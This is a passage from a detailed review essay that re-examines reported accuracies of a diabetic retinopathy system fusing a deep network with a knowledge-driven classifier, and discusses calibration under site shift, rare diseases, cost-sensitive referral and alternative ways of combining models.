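The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the three held-out collections. The last column compares unweighted fusion with the better single model, which was always the knowledge-driven classifier on these averages.

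| Training collection | Deep network | Knowledge-driven classifier | Unweighted fusion | Weighted fusion | Unweighted fusion against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 53.9 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 57.0 | +3.3 |
| Messidor | 57.0 | 67.1 | 59.2 | 67.1 | −7.9 |
| Messidor-2 | 41.1 | 65.2 | 63.7 | 65.5 | −1.5 |
| EyePACS | 50.6 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 58.4 | +1.6 |

These are the averages that Urooj and colleagues print, but one seems to be wrong. The three unweighted results after training on APTOS are 72.8, 50.6 and 54.3, which average 59.2, so the gain in that row is 2.6 points instead of 3.3.

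Unweighted fusion is between 2 and 23 percentage points more accurate than the network in every row. But the network is the weaker model, and a developer could get most of that improvement by using only the classifier. Over all twelve tests, the classifier alone averaged 62.3%, weighted fusion 62.0%, unweighted fusion 60.9% and the network 50.7%.

Unweighted fusion was more accurate than the better single model in seven of the twelve tests, equal to it in one and less accurate in four. Five of the seven gains were 1.1 points or less, and 1.1 points would be about 13 of Messidor's 1,200 photographs. The losses were larger, and one was 21.3 points.

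The biggest gain came when the two models were almost equally accurate, as the theory would predict. After training on APTOS, the network scored 66.6% on EyePACS and the classifier 66.4%, while unweighted fusion reached 72.8%. If the software was using the higher-confidence rule, it must have picked the correct model in at least 59% of the cases that exactly one model got right. This is good evidence that the two models make different mistakes, but weaker evidence of a clinical benefit. So many EyePACS patients are healthy that a combination could gain accuracy by calling more retinas healthy, even while missing more disease.

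Weighted fusion's accuracy was within one point of the classifier's in eleven of the twelve tests, probably because the tuned weights heavily favoured the classifier. The exception was the test on Messidor after training on EyePACS, where weighted fusion got 48.7% right, compared with 53.7% for the classifier and 52.9% for the network, so weights tuned on one collection may not suit another.

### The worst case

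After training on Messidor, the classifier graded 74.0% of the APTOS photographs correctly and the network 49.8%. Unweighted fusion of the two graded 52.7% correctly. If the test used all 3,662 photographs, the combined system would have graded about 780 fewer correctly than the classifier alone.

If this result came from the higher-confidence rule, which Urooj and colleagues leave unclear, the rule did worse than picking a model at random whenever the two disagreed. Random picking would have given an overall accuracy of about 61.9%, halfway between the two models' accuracies.

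The three accuracies also limit how often the rule can have picked the correct model. Let *N* be the percentage of photographs that only the network graded correctly. The classifier was right 24.2 points more often than the network, so the percentage that only the classifier graded correctly must be *N* + 24.2. Fusion was right 2.9 points more often than the network. Among the cases that exactly one model got right, the share in which the rule chose that model is therefore

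$$\frac{N + 2.9}{2N + 24.2}$$

*N* can't be more than 26, because the percentages would otherwise add up to more than 100. The share is 12% if *N* is 0 and 38% if *N* is 26. So the rule usually picked the wrong model, however much the models' errors overlapped.

An overconfident network is the most likely explanation, whether the software compared the two models' scores or added their probabilities. Galappaththige and colleagues measured the calibration of a similar vision transformer, each time training it on three of the collections and testing it on the fourth. Its expected calibration error was 0.34 on APTOS, 0.25 on Messidor, 0.23 on EyePACS and 0.17 on Messidor-2. Calibration error does not show whether scores are too high or too low, though on unfamiliar photographs they are usually too high. KG-DG's network might also behave differently from this transformer, because its researchers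 trained only the final part.

The rule can be less accurate than the better model alone, even when it chooses fairly well. After training on Messidor-2, the classifier got 69.1% of the APTOS photographs right and the network only 29.2%. Unweighted fusion got 63.6%. By the same reasoning, the higher-confidence rule would have picked the correct model in between 65% and 86% of the cases that exactly one model got right. It still scored 5.5 points below the classifier because, with the models 40 points apart, it had to choose correctly even more often to match the classifier.

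The classifier's 74.0% also deserves caution because the size of the worst loss depends on it. Banerjee and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later tested GenEval, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that receives the photograph and clinical knowledge in one prompt. GenEval averaged 69.2% over the same twelve pairs of training and test collections and beat KG-DG's classifier in ten of them. But after training on Messidor, it classified only 56.0% of APTOS photographs correctly, 18 points less than Urooj and colleagues report for their much smaller classifier. The small classifier might transfer better in this one case, but if the 74.0% is too high, the harm from fusion is smaller than it looks.

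### How much of the gap comes from a weak network

The classifier's lead partly reflects how Urooj and colleagues trained the network. Galappaththige and colleagues trained an ordinary vision transformer of about the same size on the same collections. Their transformer was more accurate than KG-DG's network in three of the four cases. The table again shows average accuracy on the three unseen collections.

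| Training collection | KG-DG's network | Ordinary vision transformer | KG-DG's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 53.9 | 57.3 | 56.6 |
| Messidor | 57.0 | 51.9 | 67.1 |
| Messidor-2 | 41.1 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| EyePACS | 50.6 | 60.8 | 60.1 |

If KG-DG had used the ordinary vision transformer instead of its own network, the two models would have been about equally accurate after training on APTOS or EyePACS. The higher-confidence rule is most likely to help when the models are equally accurate, so KG-DG may understate how much the rule could help with a better network. After training on Messidor, however, the classifier would still have been 15 points more accurate than the transformer.

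KG-DG's averages beat the best earlier methods for three of the four training collections, as Urooj and colleagues claim, but fusion was necessary for only one of the three. The classifier alone beat the best earlier method after training on Messidor (67.1% against 55.9%) or Messidor-2 (65.2% against 62.1%). After training on APTOS, the classifier alone fell short of the best earlier result (58.6%), while unweighted fusion exceeded that result by 0.6 points, going by the corrected average.

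After training on three collections, the best of the earlier methods had an average accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 62.9% for an ordinary vision transformer. Banerjee and colleagues tested this difference and found that it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so it might not recur.

### Headline figures that do not measure fusion

Urooj and colleagues report their highest accuracy for KG-DG, 84.65%, when training and testing on different photographs from APTOS. They compare it with 78.40% for a vision transformer. But gradient boosting using lesions alone, without a network, also achieved 84.65%, so the figure seems to be the knowledge-driven classifier's accuracy. They give no separate result for fusion when the training and test photographs come from the same collection, so their results don't show whether combining the models helped there.

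Urooj and colleagues left vessel measurements out of KG-DG's main version because accuracy dropped when they were included, but they probably tested the five small classifiers with and without those measurements on different photographs. They set aside a fifth of APTOS, or 732 photographs, for testing. Four of the five accuracies without vessel measurements match a whole number of correct grades out of 732 (the random forest's 81.69%, for example, is 598 out of 732). The exception is the headline figure, gradient boosting's 84.65%, which may have two digits swapped, since 84.56% would fit. None of the five accuracies with vessel measurements fits 732, but all five fit 302. If the second test set was smaller and different, part of the drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with the vessels.

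Two other headline figures appear to come from an earlier paper. Urooj and colleagues write that KG-DG raised average accuracy by 2.1% after training on three collections and by 4.2% after training on one, the same gains that Galappaththige and colleagues had reported for their own method. The 2.1% gain does not match KG-DG's results. After training on three collections, KG-DG's most accurate version averaged 63.67%, lower than the 65.5% of the best earlier method.

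The group's later papers make fusion look more consistent than it was. In both MedXAI and XAI-MeD, Urooj and colleagues summarise the single-collection tests with one "fusion" result for each training collection. They took these results from KG-DG, each time choosing the more accurate variant, which was unweighted fusion for APTOS and EyePACS and weighted fusion for Messidor and Messidor-2. Fusion is never worse than the classifier in that summary.

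Picking the better variant for each test after seeing the results gives an average of 63.4% over the twelve tests, about one point more than the classifier's 62.3%. A hospital cannot do this, because it has to install one variant before it knows which will work better on its patients. Either variant used for all twelve tests averages less than the classifier.

Both later papers also report results on one collection as averages in their text. With APTOS as the training set, Urooj and colleagues give average accuracies of 66.6% for the network, 66.4% for the classifier and 72.8% for unweighted fusion, but these are the results on EyePACS alone. The averages over the three test collections are 54.0%, 56.6% and 59.2%.

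### Conflicting results for training on three collections

Urooj and colleagues also trained the models on three collections at a time and tested them on the fourth. They have published two very different sets of fusion results for this experiment. The table shows both, with the test collections across the top. It includes invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an earlier training method designed to find features that predict the diagnosis equally well in every training collection.

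| Method | APTOS | EyePACS | Messidor | Messidor-2 | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 50.1 | 69.4 | 58.1 | 67.1 | 61.2 |
| Knowledge-driven classifier | 60.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 | 67.7 | 63.7 |
| Fusion, as published for KG-DG | 53.1 | 72.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| IRM | 52.1 | 73.2 | 51.3 | 57.2 | 58.4 |
| Fusion, as published for MedXAI and XAI-MeD | 53.1 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 75.6 | 67.95 |

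Fusion was worse on average than either model alone in the first set of results, but better than both by more than four points in the second.

The first set may be a transcription error, because it closely resembles the IRM row that Galappaththige and colleagues published two years earlier. The Messidor results are identical, and the other three differ by exactly one point. The margins of error are the same for all four collections (1.7, 0.3, 3.8 and 1.7), and so is the printed average, although KG-DG's four fusion results actually average 58.2. The margins for KG-DG's network also match those of IRM. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

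The same table appears to contain at least one other copying mistake. Galappaththige and colleagues reported an average of 63.6% for CvT-13, an ordinary vision transformer. Urooj and colleagues give 65.5%, and their four results for it are almost the same as those that Galappaththige and colleagues reported for their own improved version. A plausible explanation is that someone used existing rows as templates and did not replace every number, but Urooj and colleagues have not described any such mistake.

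Urooj and colleagues did not correct the row in the workshop version of the KG-DG paper, which came out on 11 December 2025 and still reports 58.4%. They first reported 67.95% in MedXAI the same month and repeated it in XAI-MeD in January 2026. Neither later paper mentions the earlier figure or explains the change.

The 67.95% average is also hard to interpret. The APTOS result is still 53.1%, as in the suspect row, while the Messidor and Messidor-2 results are 17 and 19 points higher than before. If the first row was a copying error, the 53.1% may be left over from it. The method may also have changed, since MedXAI uses routing. But Urooj and colleagues reuse KG-DG's fusion results elsewhere in the MedXAI paper, so it is unclear which method produced the new numbers. Until they explain the difference, neither average is usable evidence for or against the higher-confidence rule.

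Even if the 67.95% figure is correct, the combined models were 7.6 points less accurate than the classifier alone on one collection, APTOS.

### A test that would settle the question

KG-DG reports only overall accuracies for its cross-collection tests. A clinic would also need to know how often each model was right when the two disagreed, how well calibrated each was on the new photographs, and how many patients with severe or proliferative disease the higher-confidence rule missed. The group later reported results for these rare grades, but for routing rather than the higher-confidence rule.

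A decisive test would run both models on every photograph in an unfamiliar collection and save all ten probabilities with the correct grade. Researchers could then count the photographs that both models, only the classifier, only the network, or neither graded correctly, and count the harmful overrides among them. In the test on APTOS after training on Messidor, for example, the published accuracies mean that a perfect chooser could get anywhere from 74% to 100% right. The counts would show whether the network correctly graded any photographs that the classifier got wrong.

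Researchers could also use the saved probabilities to compare the fusion methods fairly, by applying each one to the same outputs. They would need to choose the method and any weights using only the training collection. Reporting the best of several variants afterwards would repeat the problem with the later summary tables.

To test whether overconfidence causes the harm, the researchers could measure each model's calibration on the new collection, both overall and in disputed cases. They could then recalibrate both models on held-out photographs from the training collection and apply the rule again. In a second version, they could recalibrate the models on some labeled photographs from the new collection. If harmful overrides fell only in the second version, the rule might still be useful at hospitals that can collect their own labeled cases. If they fell in neither, improving each model's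 calibration separately would probably not be enough.

The researchers should report the share of patients detected at each grade, especially grades 3 and 4, for each model and for the combination. Overall accuracy can hide failures there. Banerjee and colleagues found that their lesion detector could not identify new vessels. When they tried leaving various signs out of GenEval's clinical knowledge, the version without new vessels had the highest accuracy, at 73.2%, compared with 65.0% with every sign included. Removing an unreliable input may well have been sensible, but the higher accuracy does not show that the system became better at finding proliferative disease. (Messidor can't be the test collection for this part, because it has no proliferative cases.)

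The test needs enough photographs that exactly one model diagnoses correctly. If these make up 20% of Messidor, researchers would have 240 photographs for measuring how often the rule picks the correct model, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The same share of EyePACS would give them more than 17,000, with a margin under 1 point. Photographs from the same patient are not independent, so the researchers should calculate these margins by patient. Messidor-2, for example, has two photographs from each of its 874 examinations.

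If Urooj and colleagues kept their trained models, they could run nearly all of this test on the four collections without training anything new.

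## New hospitals, rare diseases and unequal costs of error

When a model becomes less accurate at a new hospital, the higher-confidence rule keeps choosing it as long as its scores stay high. Suppose that at the hospital where developers built the system, the network always scores 0.85 and is right 85% of the time, while the knowledge-driven classifier always scores 0.78 and is right 78% of the time, so choosing the network is sensible. At a second hospital with a different camera, the network's accuracy falls to 55%, but its score falls only to 0.82. The classifier's accuracy falls to 72% and its score to 0.75. The rule still chooses the network whenever the two disagree, so it gets 55 patients in 100 right, while the classifier alone would get 72.

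The second hospital would see little change in the scores. To discover the problem, it would need patients whose diagnoses it already knows.

### Scores on unfamiliar images

Softmax divides all the probability among the diagnoses in the training data and leaves none for the possibility that an image fits none of them. An unfamiliar image that resembles one known class can therefore get a very high score. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) describes a network that identifies surgical instruments. When it labeled an image "grasper", its average score was 79% for familiar images and 94% for images from another collection. Inside the network, most of the images from the other collection lay close to the graspers, apparently because they did not clearly belong with any other instrument.

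*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dangerous pattern in retinal photographs. A deep network trained on the APTOS collection detected 92.7% of referable cases there but only 35.0% in Messidor-2, where it graded 86.4% of the photographs as healthy when 58.3% were.

The network's probabilities had shifted a long way. The cut-off on the combined probability of grades 2 to 4 that best separated referable patients from the rest was 0.187 on APTOS and 0.007 on Messidor-2. Even with the lower cut-off, the network missed about a third of the referable cases, so it must have given those patients a probability of referable disease below about 1%. Most of the remaining 99% probably went to "no retinopathy", because the network rarely predicted mild disease. Hardly any knowledge-driven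 classifier could be more confident than that, however clearly it had detected the lesions.

Tests on familiar data did not reveal how poorly the network would detect referable cases in a new dataset. Boumeshed and colleagues trained the network four times from different random starting points. Its agreement with human grades on APTOS hardly varied, but the share of referable cases it detected on Messidor-2 ranged from 16% to 35%.

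Replacing a deep network with a simpler model doesn't guarantee that predicted probabilities will stay accurate for patients from elsewhere. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a random forest, which averages many decision trees, for predicting whether a thyroid cancer will resist radioiodine treatment. On data from elsewhere, it still separated high-risk from low-risk patients well, with an area under the ROC curve near 0.90, but only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted.

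### Whether recalibration survives the move

Models that are almost perfectly calibrated where they were trained can be badly calibrated elsewhere. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 pretrained networks on photographs of white blood cells. They fitted a small classifier to each network's output using cells from one scanner, then applied it to three collections of images taken with other equipment, including a smartphone on a microscope. The average expected calibration error rose from 0.004 to 0.35.

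Temperature scaling on the original scanner barely helped, because the model's confidence needed no correction there. The fitted temperature was close to 1, and the error on the new collections fell only to 0.32. The error fell to 0.07 when the researchers instead fitted the temperature to cells from each new collection, which required labels from the new site.

Recalibration at the old site can also raise a model's confidence in its wrong answers at a new one. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* tested two networks that look for a collapsed lung and for fluid around the lungs. Both networks were underconfident on the 202 X-rays used for recalibration, so temperature scaling raised their scores. On X-rays from a second hospital system, the overall calibration error hardly changed, but the average confidence in wrong answers rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points for both networks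 and both conditions. Some rise was inevitable because the scaling raised every score, but the scaling brought no clear improvement. Under the higher-confidence rule, higher scores on wrong answers lead to more harmful overrides, unless the other model's scores rise as well.

Developers also cannot find the best recalibration method for images from elsewhere by testing on familiar ones. Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues' *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven methods by calibration error on familiar images, then again on images from elsewhere. It repeated this for eight networks trained on paired images and text, using retinal photographs, X-rays and tissue slides. Over 30 comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. None of the 30 showed a statistically significant match.

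The choice between two combined systems can be just as unstable. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of combining several networks, a mix and a vote. The vote was better calibrated on one outside collection of retinal photographs (0.046 against 0.083, where lower is better), but the mix was better calibrated on another (0.051 against 0.072).

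Calibration error doesn't always rise at a new site. Sulman and colleagues trained networks to grade retinopathy without any EyePACS photographs, then tested them on EyePACS. Before recalibration, the errors were 0.20 to 0.22, within the 0.17 to 0.27 range on familiar collections, though calibration was poor on those too.

Part of the problem on EyePACS was that its graders drew the boundaries between grades in different places. When Sulman and colleagues refitted the boundaries using 200 labeled EyePACS photographs, one automated grader's agreement with the human grades rose from 0.524 to 0.597. A version trained with EyePACS photographs scored 0.746. A few hundred local cases are worth collecting, but they can't make up for information that the network fails to extract from the new photographs.

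### Whether confidence scores detect errors

A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine ways of scoring confidence on six medical datasets, including EyePACS. The scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one more than 75% of the time on every dataset. But they missed many errors, and none of the elaborate methods consistently beat the ordinary softmax score.

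A score that detects errors well can still be unsuitable for the higher-confidence rule, as with the earlier network whose scores never fell below 0.88. Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that give identical answers and rank them in the same order by confidence. One is perfectly calibrated, and the other's scores all lie between 0.9 and 1. Their calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but they separate right answers from wrong ones equally well.

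These tests mostly used images like those in the training data. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added images from new sites, damaged images and variants of disease missing from the training data. They discarded the least confident answers one at a time, measured the error rate among the remaining answers at each step, and averaged those rates. Good confidence scores should lower this average, because wrong answers are discarded first. The table shows the results for ordinary softmax confidence, in percent.

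| Task | Familiar images | Damaged images | New site or batch | Unseen disease variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

For skin lesions, a new hospital made little difference, but with unfamiliar types of lesion, about half of the remaining answers were wrong on average. The model confidently labels a malignant lesion benign when it looks like the benign ones in the training data. None of the alternative scores reliably prevented such errors. One of them beat all the others when the new skin images came from a clinic in New York but did poorly when they came from Barcelona.

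Confidence cut-offs can transfer to new laboratories if developers adapt the model first. In *Augmenting the Pathology Lab*, Ianni, Soans and colleagues (2019) tested a skin biopsy classifier made by the company Proscia. They chose three cut-offs at one laboratory to give 90%, 95% and 98% accuracy, and applied them at three others after tuning the classifier on about 520 slides from each. The accuracies there were 83%, 94% and 98%, but only 20% of specimens passed the strictest cut-off.

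### Rare diseases

The higher-confidence rule tends to miss rare diseases, even if both models are well calibrated. If a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000, and a finding is 200 times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't, the probability of disease given the finding is about 0.17 (odds of 200 to 999). A calibrated model would then report "disease absent" with a confidence of 0.83. That answer would be right for most patients with the finding, but wrong for all of those who have the disease.

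Real networks are also trained on too few examples of rare diseases. A network trained on only a handful of cases of a disease may not learn what distinguishes it from a more common one that looks similar, so it gives most of the probability to the common one. *NeuroPlast* describes a network that detected 45.2% of melanoma cases in its original collection of skin images from Vienna, but only 18.6% in images from Barcelona. Its overall accuracy fell less, from 81.7% to 65.2%.

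The overall calibration error can't show much about a disease this rare. If 1% of patients have it, their scores can change the total by at most 0.01, even if the model is completely certain and wrong about all of them. *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* instead averages the calibration errors of separate diagnoses, which gives rare ones equal weight. The average rose from 0.124 to 0.210 at a new site, where the largest errors were for the two least common diagnoses, heart attack and thickened heart muscle.

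Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, showed that a good overall calibration figure can be misleading. They tested a network that predicts 25 conditions from intensive care records and chest X-rays. Its overall calibration error was only about 2 percentage points, but withholding its least confident predictions made its performance on the rest worse, when it should have improved it. The area under the ROC curve was 0.739 for all predictions and averaged 0.705 as the researchers withheld more and more. A large part of the reason was that, for underrepresented conditions, the network was often confident when wrong and unsure when right.

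Temperature scaling did not change the 0.705 figure. When the researchers instead gave rare conditions more weight in training, the figure rose to 0.764, but overall calibration error more than doubled, to 4.9 points. A developer who chose the version with the lower overall calibration error would have picked the one whose confidence was less useful.

Knowledge-driven models may have their greatest advantage with rare diseases, because an expert can describe a disease that has too few recorded patients to train a network. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested several diagnostic systems on lists of clinical findings from 2,000 patients. Eight small language models put the correct diagnosis first in around 40% of cases of more common diseases, but in at most 4.6% of cases of diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000. A program that compares the findings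 with written profiles of 8,553 diseases was right in 25.6% of these ultra-rare cases.

The small language models' stated confidence remained far too high on those cases. Jiang and colleagues did not test the higher-confidence rule, but if a developer used it to combine one of these models with the profile-matching program, the rule could select the language model's diagnosis when the two disagreed about diseases the model almost never identifies. The three configurations of larger language models they tested came closer to the program's accuracy, with correct diagnoses in 15.8% to 22.4% of ultra-rare cases. They were still less accurate than the program, but the difference could be due to chance.

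### When both models miss the same disease

The harm described so far occurs when the models disagree. But two models that use the same photograph can also give the same wrong answer, leaving no disagreement to resolve. For example, if the photograph is blurred, both may output "no retinopathy" with high scores.

Patients with blurred retinal photographs are more likely to have referable disease. Advanced retinopathy can cause bleeding into the clear gel that fills the eye, which clouds the picture. *From discarding to leveraging* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often photographs of different quality showed referable disease. In the EyeQ collection, 17.4% of good photographs did, compared with 27.8% of those of the worst quality. In the DDR collection, the share rose from 28.6% to 81.9%, but these figures are less certain because a model rated the photographs' quality.

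Those numbers limit what we can conclude when the models agree. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that on the worst DDR photographs, both models report "no retinopathy" for 95% of patients without referable disease and 60% of patients with it. Of every 1,000 patients with such photographs, 819 have referable disease. Both models would call 491 of them healthy, along with 172 of the 181 patients without referable disease. So 74% of the patients whom both models call healthy would need a referral. Even if both models missed far fewer of the same patients, many of those they called healthy would still be sick, because the disease is so common in this group.

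Both models can also make errors if shared software gives them the same wrongly processed photograph. Boumeshed and colleagues found that leaving out one contrast adjustment on Messidor-2 reduced the share of referable cases their network detected from 35.0% to 21.9%. The models can learn the same mistakes from their training labels as well. Among the APTOS training photographs, the researchers found 221 pairs of near-identical images, 52 of which had different grades for the two copies.

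### When a missed case costs more than a needless referral

The most probable diagnosis isn't always the best basis for action. Suppose the network outputs "no disease" at 0.90 confidence and the knowledge-driven classifier outputs "proliferative disease" at 0.70. The higher-confidence rule selects "no disease", and the patient goes home. Untreated proliferative disease can cause blindness, which is worse than the extra appointment and worry caused by a needless referral.

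A clinic can take this into account by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. For an action *a*, such as referring the patient, the expected cost is

$$\text{EC}(a) = \sum_{c} p(c)\, L(a, c)$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of diagnosis *c*, and *L*(*a*, *c*) is the cost of taking action *a* when *c* is the true diagnosis. Let a needless referral cost 1 and a missed case cost 50, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If each model puts the rest of its probability on the other diagnosis, the expected costs are as follows:

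| Source of the probabilities | Probability of proliferative disease | Expected cost of not referring | Expected cost of referring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge-driven classifier | 0.70 | 35.0 | 0.3 |

Both models' probabilities support a referral, although the models disagree about the diagnosis. The higher-confidence rule sends the patient home because it uses only the network's 0.90 and leaves out the 0.10 probability that the patient has something else.

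Referral has the lower expected cost whenever the probability *p* of disease satisfies 50*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/51 (about 0.02). The network's probability of 0.10 is about five times that threshold. Referral would still have the lower expected cost if only a quarter of that probability, 0.025, belonged to proliferative disease and the rest to a condition that needed no referral.

The ratio of 50 to 1 means that the clinic accepts up to 50 needless referrals to avoid one missed case. This is a judgment, and a clinic with few specialists might choose a lower ratio. At 5 to 1, the cut-off would be 1/6, so the classifier's 0.70 would still lead to a referral but the network's 0.10 would not.

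Expected cost depends on accurate probabilities, and small probabilities matter most when missing a case is much worse than a needless referral. The network that Boumeshed and colleagues applied to Messidor-2 gave about a third of patients with referable disease a probability below 0.01. A clinic using only that network's probabilities would send those patients home even with a referral cut-off as low as 0.02. Overconfidence that looks small in terms of accuracy, such as 0.99 instead of 0.95 confidence that a patient has no referable disease, can reverse a referral decision.

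### What the clinician sees

If the software displays only the rule's output, the clinician in this example sees "no disease, 90%". The screen would look the same if both models had agreed. The clinician has no reason to look for new vessels, even though one model estimated a 70% chance of proliferative disease.

A clinician who reviews the photograph might still catch the error, but experiments suggest that clinicians often follow wrong advice. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues as evidence that incorrect predictions can mislead even experts. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category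 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomized experiment the same year with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of sudden breathing failure. Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without advice.

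Neither experiment tested advice that concealed a disagreement between two models, so they don't show how much a visible warning of such a disagreement would help. But given their results, we can't safely assume that a clinician will correct the rule's harmful overrides.

Disclosure rules offer only partial protection. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published nonbinding draft guidance for makers of AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including results for subgroups of patients, and describing known limitations in the labeling. A confidence interval shows how precisely a study measured the device's average performance, which might be a detection rate between 85% and 91%. A clinician can't learn from it that the software has discarded a diagnosis of proliferative disease for the patient in the room.

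## Other ways to combine the two models

The higher-confidence rule ignores how accurate each model has been. A developer who has tested both models on patients with known diagnoses can use the results to set weights, fit a formula, choose a threshold or build a decision tree. Most published tests of these methods have been on combinations of several deep networks, so they are only a rough guide to pairing a network with a knowledge-driven classifier.

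### Fixed weights

A weighted average of the two models' probabilities gives the same diagnosis as the higher-confidence rule when the weights are equal and there are only two possible diagnoses. Unequal weights favour the model that did better in testing and limit how much an overconfident model can affect the result.

Let *w* be the network's weight and 1 − *w* the classifier's. When the models disagree, the classifier's diagnosis gets a higher total than the network's if

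$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{KD}} > w\,L_{\text{DL}}$$

*L*_DL is the network's probability for its own diagnosis minus its probability for the classifier's diagnosis. *L*_KD is the same lead in the classifier's probabilities. Neither lead can exceed 1, so if the network's weight is 0.3, the classifier wins whenever its lead is above 0.43, however certain the network is. A weight of 0.7 gives the network the same advantage over the classifier.

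Developers usually choose the weights by trying many values on held-out patients. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), a chest X-ray system, blends boosted trees with the average of several networks. For each disease, it tests weights for the trees from 0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.025. Developers can tune a single weight for all diseases on few patients, but tuning a separate weight for a rare disease depends on how many cases of it they have.

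Weighting works fairly well on familiar data. *From Pixels to Explanations* (Khokhar, Gravino and colleagues, 2026) combined deep networks that grade retinopathy on the APTOS collection. It compared a vote, a weighted average and a trained combiner, and the weighted average was the most consistent across five rounds of testing. Its agreement with human grades was 0.934, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.919 for the best single network. A version that drew on different networks for different grades brought no reliable improvement. All the photographs came from one collection, so the experiment doesn't show how well the weights would work at a new hospital.

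Fixed weights fail when the better model changes from site to site. After training on three collections, KG-DG's classifier was much more accurate than its network on APTOS but slightly less accurate on EyePACS. A hospital with few labeled photographs can't tell which of these two collections it resembles. If the developer sets the network's weight at 0.7, it stays there even when a new camera ruins the network's accuracy. In one of KG-DG's tests on a new collection, the weighted version was less accurate than either model alone.

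### Trained combiners

A trained combiner, also called stacking, is a small extra model that takes the other models' outputs as its inputs. Logistic regression is a common choice. For a decision about referral, let *p* be the network's probability that the patient needs one and *q* the classifier's. The combiner's probability is

$$P(\text{refer}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta_2 \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

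The logarithms turn the probabilities into log-odds, and σ turns the total back into a probability. Training chooses the three β values that best predict which patients needed a referral. (In *PulmoSight-XAI*, the regression takes the probabilities themselves instead of the log-odds.)

If β₀ is 0 and the other two coefficients are 1, the formula multiplies the two models' odds. With two possible diagnoses, this gives the same decision as the higher-confidence rule. Training can change the coefficients. For example, if the network has often been overconfident, training might give it a coefficient of 0.4 and the classifier 1.1, with β₀ still 0. Suppose the network then gives a patient a 0.05 probability of needing a referral and the classifier gives 0.80. The higher-confidence rule would send the patient home, because the network is 95% confident. The combiner would add 0.4 × −2.94 and 1.1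 × 1.39 to get 0.35, which is a probability of 0.59, and the patient would get a referral.

A combiner can also learn from the two scores together. In the earlier example of two calibrated models, it could learn to use the classifier's diagnosis whenever the classifier scored 0.85, and so regain the five correct diagnoses that the higher-confidence rule lost.

The combiner has to learn from patients neither model was trained on. Suppose a network diagnoses 99% of its training patients correctly but only 80% of new ones. A combiner fitted to the training patients would learn to follow the network almost always, and so would keep the overconfidence it was supposed to correct. Duin's 2002 warning about overtrained classifiers applies here too. Developers with little data can split the patients into five parts, train the models on four, record their outputs on the fifth, and repeat until every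 patient has outputs from models trained without that patient.

Combining two retinopathy graders to make a referral decision takes only three coefficients. Combining all ten of their probabilities to predict a grade takes 55, with a constant and ten coefficients for each of the five grades, and some of these would depend on a handful of severe cases.

The most careful recent medical comparison found little benefit from that extra complexity. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, combined networks that look for 14 findings in chest X-rays. Five of the networks were trained on everyday photographs before their X-ray training, and a sixth, EVA-X-S, was trained on about 520,000 chest X-rays. They fitted their combiners on 8,536 held-out images and tested them on 25,596 others.

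Their simplest method was a plain average. "Calibrated averaging" recalibrated each network with Platt scaling, then averaged the log-odds. "Label-wise stacking" fitted a logistic regression for each finding, using only the networks' probabilities for that finding. "Full stacking" gave each regression every network's probabilities for all 14 findings, or 70 inputs for five networks.

Full stacking had a lower area under the ROC curve than calibrated averaging in all six comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.032. The large losses occurred when most of the input probabilities were close to zero, probably because the regression penalized large coefficients and so could not respond enough to such small numbers. Using log-odds as inputs might avoid this, but Seelaboyina and Khan did not test it. Label-wise stacking of the five networks scored 0.818 on the test images, compared with 0.814 for the plain average,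 but the researchers did not test whether that difference was more than chance.

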